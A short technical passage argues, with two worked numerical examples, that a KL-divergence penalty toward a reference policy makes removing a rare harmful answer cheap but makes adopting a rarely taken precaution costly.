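If the default itself is faulty, a KL penalty also discourages correcting it, by an amount that depends on the fault. Suppose a reference policy gives a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 0.1 per cent, while leaving its other answers in proportion, adds only 0.10 nats of divergence. If the policy instead takes a necessary precaution 0.1 per cent of the time, raising that to 90 per cent adds 5.9 nats. The penalty therefore does little to stop developers from removing an occasional harmful answer, but it strongly discourages adding a precaution that the default almost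 never takes.
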